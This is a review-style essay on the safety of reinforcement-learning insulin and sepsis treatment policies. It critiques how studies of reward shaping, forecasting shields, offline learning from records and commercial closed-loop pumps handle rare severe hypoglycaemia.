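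Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, start from an earlier reward function that gives −15 when glucose is 40 mg/dL or less and between −1 and 0 otherwise. They smooth it between 40 and 70 mg/dL so that the reward decreases steadily as glucose falls. Even a penalty of −15 has little effect on the average when such readings are rare, since one in 1,000 days lowers the daily average by 0.015 points.

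None of the four relies on the reward alone.

| System | Protection besides the base reward | What it reports about severe lows |
|---|---|---|
| Desman and colleagues | Penalty for large doses, cap of 10 units an hour | No rate in the main text |
| Deng and colleagues | Cap of 90 thousandths of a unit a minute | Less time under 80 mg/dL, with few lows to learn from |
| Zhao and colleagues | Doses scaled by the latest readings, no insulin under 80 mg/dL | No time under 50 mg/dL in 30 simulated patients over 10 days |
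| Huang and colleagues | Rejection of doses forecast to take glucose under 54 mg/dL | No increase in severe events |

The third result is the most encouraging. In the same simulator, a conventional controller that received meal announcements left patients with glucose below 50 mg/dL 0.31% of the time. But 300 patient-days without such a low only show that the daily risk is below about 1%, even if the days were independent.

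The dose scaling also uses only current and past readings. Zhao and colleagues multiply each dose by the current reading divided by 112.5, and by the square of the ratio between the last two readings. A patient with a steady reading of 130 therefore gets 16% more insulin, even if a large earlier dose has yet to take effect. Huang and colleagues criticise the method for reacting to lows without anticipating them, so their own limiter uses a forecast. In their abstract, they claim only that severe events did not become more common.

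Sometimes the reported averages are themselves a warning. Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026), in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, trained a dosing model on the records of 12 people. They report a mean glucose of 80 mg/dL and 64% time in range, and describe this as effective control. If both figures describe the same readings, simple arithmetic shows otherwise:

1. The 64% of readings in range are each at least 70, so they contribute at least 44.8 to the mean of 80.
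2. That leaves about 35 for all the other readings.
3. Each reading above 180 contributes at least 180 times its share, so at most 20% of readings can be that high.
4. The remaining 16% or more must be under 70.

The American Diabetes Association recommends less than 4% for most adults.

### One training patient, nine test patients

A controller that meets its safety limit in training may break it when treating someone whose body responds differently to insulin. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, ICML 2026) tested this with eight CMDP algorithms, including CPO.

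Their simulator has 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each can have type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one. Every five minutes the controller can recommend insulin or food, while any background insulin follows a fixed schedule. For each combination of age group and diabetes type, the researchers trained a policy on one patient in one-day runs, then tested it on the other nine for seven days without further training.

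The cost in this study does reflect severity. Counting only the terms for the glucose level, a reading of 69 mg/dL has a cost of 0.05 and a reading of 40 mg/dL has a cost of 3.3. But the limit on expected cost was 100 a day, so a policy with no other costs could average 30 readings of 40 mg/dL a day, or two and a half hours at that level, and stay within the limit. Kwon and colleagues judged the policies by time in range and a risk index, not by this limit. The index also weighs low glucose more heavily than high glucose, but it is an average over the whole run.

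Time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points on the new patients for seven of the eight algorithms. CPO's time in range fell from 87.3% to 76.7%, and its risk index rose from 4.1 to 5.7. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, already performed poorly on its own training patient, with only 37% time in range. The tests on the training patients also lasted seven days, so test length does not explain the drop.

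Part of the loss on new patients may arise because the study always trained on patient number 1 in each age group, and these patients may be easier to treat. Zhao and colleagues used virtual patients from the same software library and trained a separate controller for each, so unfamiliarity cannot explain differences between their patients. The three patients numbered 1 averaged 92.1% time in range, 6.4 points more than the 85.7% average of the other 27. (They used one of the three for preliminary experiments, which may have raised its score.) The two studies' simulators differ, so the 6.4-point gap does not transfer directly. Training a policy on each test patient would show how much of the loss comes from the patient being new.

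Even the "unshielded" test patients had some protection, because the simulator itself rejected any mealtime or correction dose when the sensor read under 70, enforced an hour between doses and allowed at most eight a day. Despite these safeguards, policies that met their limits in training still left these patients with frequent low blood sugar.

### A shield that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that needs no retraining. It works on the probabilities that the policy assigns to its possible actions:

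1. It takes the most probable insulin doses and pairs each with every possible meal size.
2. A neural network forecasts glucose after each combination, for up to two hours. It adapts to the patient by reweighting a set of learned response patterns to fit recent readings.
3. If the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL at any point, or rises above an upper threshold, the shield makes that action less probable.
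4. If glucose is already under 60, the shield favours 15 grams of carbohydrate and opposes any insulin, whatever the forecast.

The threshold of 80 is 10 above the clinical limit of 70 to allow for forecast error. The paper's theorem applies when, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never exceeds the true glucose by more than 10 during the window. A dose whose forecast stays at 80 or above then keeps true glucose at 70 or above throughout the window, also with probability at least 1 − α, because subtracting an error of at most 10 from a forecast of at least 80 leaves at least 70.

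The theorem is correct, but the experiments do not establish its main assumption. The typical forecast error in the main accuracy test was 4.4 mg/dL, and Kwon and colleagues set the margin at about twice that. In a separate test on unseen patients, the average absolute error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1. If errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, an average of 8 would put the forecast more than 10 mg/dL too high about 16% of the time, and an average of 30 would do so about 40% of the time. Errors may be smaller when glucose is low, which is when they matter most, but an overall average cannot show whether they are.

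The shield can also fail to prevent rare harm even when the forecasts it relies on are usually right. Suppose the forecasts are reliable 99% of the time and 1 proposed dose in 1,000 would cause a low. The network could misjudge every dangerous dose and still be right 99% of the time, and the shield would then permit all of them. Requiring 99% reliability separately in every situation would fix this problem, but dangerous situations have the least data for checking whether the requirement is met.

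The guarantee also covers only one two-hour forecast window, while rapid-acting insulin can work for up to four hours. If α is 1% and errors are independent, the chance of at least one failure across the 12 separate windows in a day would be about 11%.

The shield as implemented is weaker than the theorem assumes, because it makes unsafe actions less likely but still possible. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of an unsafe action's probability and then rescales all the probabilities. With a subtraction of 5, an unsafe dose that the policy would have chosen half the time still has a 0.7% probability. With 10, the probability is 1 in 22,000. Only the few most probable doses get a forecast, so the rest become relatively more likely when the shield penalises any of those few.

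The forecast check is also switched off when glucose is between 60 and 80. Kwon and colleagues found that small errors in this range made the shield overreact and repeatedly recommend eating. In this range they rely on the original policy, the simulator's ban on doses when glucose is below 70, and a penalty on larger doses when it is 70 or higher. The forecast therefore doesn't protect a patient whose glucose is 75 and falling.

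### What happened to the lows

On average, the shield helped considerably. Its largest gains were in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where it added 13.5 points of time in range to CPO and 14.2 to PPO-Lag, an algorithm that adjusts its penalty with a Lagrange multiplier. It did little for PCPO because the shield can only choose among the actions a policy proposes. When simulated patients followed only half of the recommendations, the shield still added between 2 and 5 points, although the researchers picked the penalty strength that scored best in that same test.

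The appendix reports how often glucose went under 70 and over 180, but it gives no separate rate for readings under 54, so the study cannot show whether the shield prevented severe lows. For type 1 diabetes, the table compares the forecasting shield with a simpler one that follows fixed rules. The simpler shield gives carbohydrate when glucose is under 70, blocks insulin doses when glucose is under 100 and falling, and forces a correction dose when glucose is over 250 and little insulin is active.

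| Algorithm | No shield | Forecasting shield | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 12.4% low, 0.3% high | 5.5% low, 0.2% high | 1.8% low, 7.1% high |
| PPO-Lag | 13.3% low, 2.0% high | 4.0% low, 2.4% high | 3.5% low, 14.2% high |
| CRPO | 13.1% low, 2.9% high | 10.3% low, 0.3% high | 2.3% low, 12.7% high |

Kwon and colleagues treat the fixed rules as a failure because they raised the risk index and often reduced time in range. But in type 1 diabetes, the fixed rules produced fewer lows than the forecasting shield for all eight algorithms. An engineer would therefore choose the fixed rules here to avoid lows, or the forecasting shield to maximise time in range. Kwon and colleagues also state that the forecasting shield consistently reduced both lows and highs, which is slightly wrong because highs rose for four of the eight algorithms, including PPO-Lag.

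An average over training runs can hide a bad run, just as an average over days can hide a bad day. For CPO in type 2 diabetes without a pump, the shield lowered the average rate of lows from 16.5% to 9.7%, with a standard deviation of 16.6%. If the average covers three training runs, as the paper's results generally do, one run must have had a rate near 29% and the other two must have had almost no lows. A patient would receive a single trained policy, which might be the bad one.

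Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts, and that real patients would need a separate trial.

### Learning from records

An algorithm can learn from hospital records without experimenting on patients, but the records contain few of the harmful events that matter most for training, because doctors try to prevent them. Only 7.6% of the patients in the records that Desman and colleagues used to develop GLUCOSE had any blood glucose reading under 70 mg/dL. The training set covers one day for each of 5,228 patients, so if severe hypoglycaemia occurred on 1 in 1,000 of those days, the set would contain about five cases.

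Deng and colleagues studied six patients, and clinically significant low glucose occurred mainly in one of them. They acknowledge that their study is therefore weaker evidence for preventing lows than for controlling high glucose. They also smoothed the data and reduced it to one value an hour, which can erase a short low.

A learner may also overestimate the value of a dose that doctors rarely give, because nothing in the records contradicts its estimate. Offline methods, which learn only from existing data, therefore keep the policy close to what doctors did. GLUCOSE uses conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of doses unlike those in the data. Deng and colleagues tested two algorithms, one that chooses only among doses similar to recorded ones and another that penalises the distance from them.

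This restraint excludes wild guesses, but it does not show that a familiar dose is safe for a particular patient. Zhao and colleagues describe a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that considers only treatments given to more than 1% of the 300 most similar patients. A treatment therefore qualifies if at least four of those patients received it. Even if all four did well, the risk of harm could be as high as 53% at the usual 95% confidence level.

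Testing a policy on records is also difficult because the records show what happened under the doctors' doses. In the internal test, GLUCOSE agreed exactly with the doctors in 27% of hours. If agreement were independent from hour to hour, the chance of agreeing for a full day would be about 3 in 100 trillion. Agreement in fact clusters in some patients, but few records can show a full day of the treatment GLUCOSE would have given. Desman and colleagues therefore trained another model to estimate the average reward GLUCOSE would have earned.

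By that estimate, GLUCOSE scored 0.0 in the internal test and the doctors scored −1.29. At other hospitals, GLUCOSE scored −0.63 and the doctors −1.02, so its advantage shrank from 1.29 points to 0.39. One likely reason is that the researchers had trained 200 models and kept the one that did best in the internal test. Differences between the hospitals may also have contributed.

Desman and colleagues also found that time in range was highest for patients whose doses matched GLUCOSE's recommendations. This does not show that following the recommendations would help. A stable patient who needs no insulin would tend to have good glucose readings anyway, and the doctor's dose would match the model's recommendation because both would be zero.

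The strongest safety evidence for GLUCOSE comes from two senior intensive care doctors, who rated the risk of hypoglycaemia for 20 patients without knowing who had proposed each set of doses. GLUCOSE's doses scored at least as well as those of senior heart surgery specialists. GLUCOSE also recommended less insulin in the cases where it differed most from the treating doctors. In the internal test, it recommended 1.8 units an hour in these cases where doctors had given 5.9, at an average glucose of 142 mg/dL. Twenty patients are enough to reveal frequent overdosing, but too few to detect a dangerous recommendation that occurs once in 1,000 patients.

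### The dispute over sepsis

The best-known medical policy learned from records is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The reward depends on whether the patient survives. Komorowski's team found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations.

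That comparison has the same weakness as the one for GLUCOSE. In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the treatments that the AI Clinician proposed for individual patients and disputed the claim that it had learned the best strategy. In 2018, Omer Gottesman and colleagues had also used sepsis as an example to warn that when a new policy departs from what doctors did, the estimate of its value can depend on very few patient histories.

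In a 2022 study led by Paul Festor, some of the original team tested the AI Clinician for four kinds of hazardous decision, which they defined with the help of clinical experts. On past records, it made fewer of these decisions than doctors in three of the four scenarios, with no statistically significant difference in the fourth. The team then added the hazards to the reward and retrained the policy, which made it safer by these measures without lowering its estimated performance.

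Such a check is more informative about harm than average reward, because a reader can see which mistakes it covers. It cannot detect hazards that the experts did not list. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that the doctors may have had reasons, missing from the records, for some decisions that appear hazardous.

### Finding treatments to avoid

Mehdi Fatemi and colleagues proposed a less ambitious use of records in 2021. Their method looks for "medical dead-ends", states from which a patient will die whatever doctors do, and for treatments likely to lead there. It does not look for the best treatment. A dead-end is the medical counterpart of a state outside the viability kernel.

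The method gives a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return after treatment a in state s. Then −Q(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment. Fatemi and colleagues limit how often a policy may choose it:

π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a).

If a patient has a 30% chance of dying after a treatment even with the best later care, Q is −0.3, and the policy may choose the treatment at most 70% of the time. A treatment that is certain to lead to a dead end has a Q of −1, so the policy may never choose it. In records of patients with sepsis, the method identified apparent dead ends and cases where doctors had given treatments it would have advised against.

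This approach works well with patient records because it needs evidence only that a treatment is bad, not about every alternative. It is much weaker against rare harm. A treatment with a 1-in-1,000 risk of death has a Q of −0.001, so the rule allows it 99.9% of the time. Death from sepsis is also common enough to provide many examples, unlike severe hypoglycaemia. If no doctor in the records tried the treatment that would have saved a patient, the method may mistake a survivable state for a dead-end.

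### What approved pumps do

Commercial systems are more conservative. Huang and colleagues report that those approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use either PID control or model predictive control. PID control sets the dose based on the gap between glucose and its target, how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. Model predictive control uses a model of the patient to forecast glucose and plans doses based on the forecast.

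Tandem's Control-IQ, which the FDA authorised in 2019, shows how such a system limits its own doses. It forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. In its standard setting, it reduces background insulin if the forecast is under 112.5 mg/dL and stops it if the forecast is under 70. If the forecast is over 180, it can automatically give 60% of the calculated correction dose, at most once an hour. A reader can check each of these rules without knowing how a neural network reached its decision.

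Simpler devices only suspend insulin. In 2013, Richard Bergenstal and colleagues reported a three-month trial of one such device with 247 patients. The pump stopped insulin for up to two hours when glucose fell to a preset level. Four patients had severe hypoglycaemia, all in the group without this feature. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because even if the feature had no effect, all four would fall in the comparison group about 7% of the time.

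In 2016 Bergenstal and colleagues reported the main safety study of the MiniMed 670G, the first commercial system to raise and lower background insulin automatically. They observed no severe hypoglycaemia in 124 patients over 12,389 patient-days. If those days were independent, the daily risk would be below about 1 in 4,100. If the risk depended entirely on the patient, the study would show only that fewer than about 2.4% of patients were vulnerable. The study had no comparison group.

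In 2019, Sue Brown and colleagues compared Control-IQ with an ordinary sensor and pump over six months. Among 168 patients, time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed near 60% without it. The trial showed better average control, but it could not show a reduction in severe hypoglycaemia because nobody in either group had any.

A 2022 trial of the iLet "bionic pancreas", which starts from the patient's weight and adapts its doses automatically, had enough severe events to compare. Over 13 weeks, the device raised time in range by 11 percentage points compared with standard care. Severe hypoglycaemia occurred at a rate of 17.7 episodes per 100 patient-years with the device and 10.8 with standard care, or about one episode every 2,100 patient-days and one every 3,400. The difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only about ten episodes in the device group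 and three in the standard-care group. The FDA cleared the device in 2023.

Detecting a difference in severe episodes would take a far larger study than the iLet trial, which had about 80 patient-years. Suppose standard care leads to 10 severe episodes per 100 patient-years and a new device halves that. A trial would need about 900 patient-years to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, if episodes are independent.

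### Learned doses on real patients

Few dosing policies from reinforcement learning have reached patients. In 2023, Guangyu Wang and colleagues tried one on 16 people with type 2 diabetes. Average daily glucose fell from about 200 mg/dL to 155, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia. All 16 received the learned doses, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the doses from that of other care. Even with no severe episodes among 16 patients, up to 17% of similar patients could have one over the same period.

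A simulator cannot replace such trials. In 2008 the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator as a substitute for animal tests before human trials of automated insulin systems, though several papers describe the simulator itself as approved or accepted. Zhao and colleagues needed over 4,000 simulated days, or about 11 years, to train a controller for one patient, and they say the treatment failures during training would be intolerable in reality.

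Desman and colleagues propose introducing GLUCOSE in stages. It would first run in a hospital without anyone acting on its recommendations, so that researchers could compare them with current practice. A clinical trial would follow. Desman and colleagues also see the cap of 10 units an hour as a way to keep a doctor involved, since any higher dose would require a human decision.

Later updates also need evidence. Under guidance the FDA completed in December 2024, manufacturers of AI-enabled devices can submit a plan for future changes that explains how they will test each one. If the agency authorises the plan, they can make those changes without a new application.
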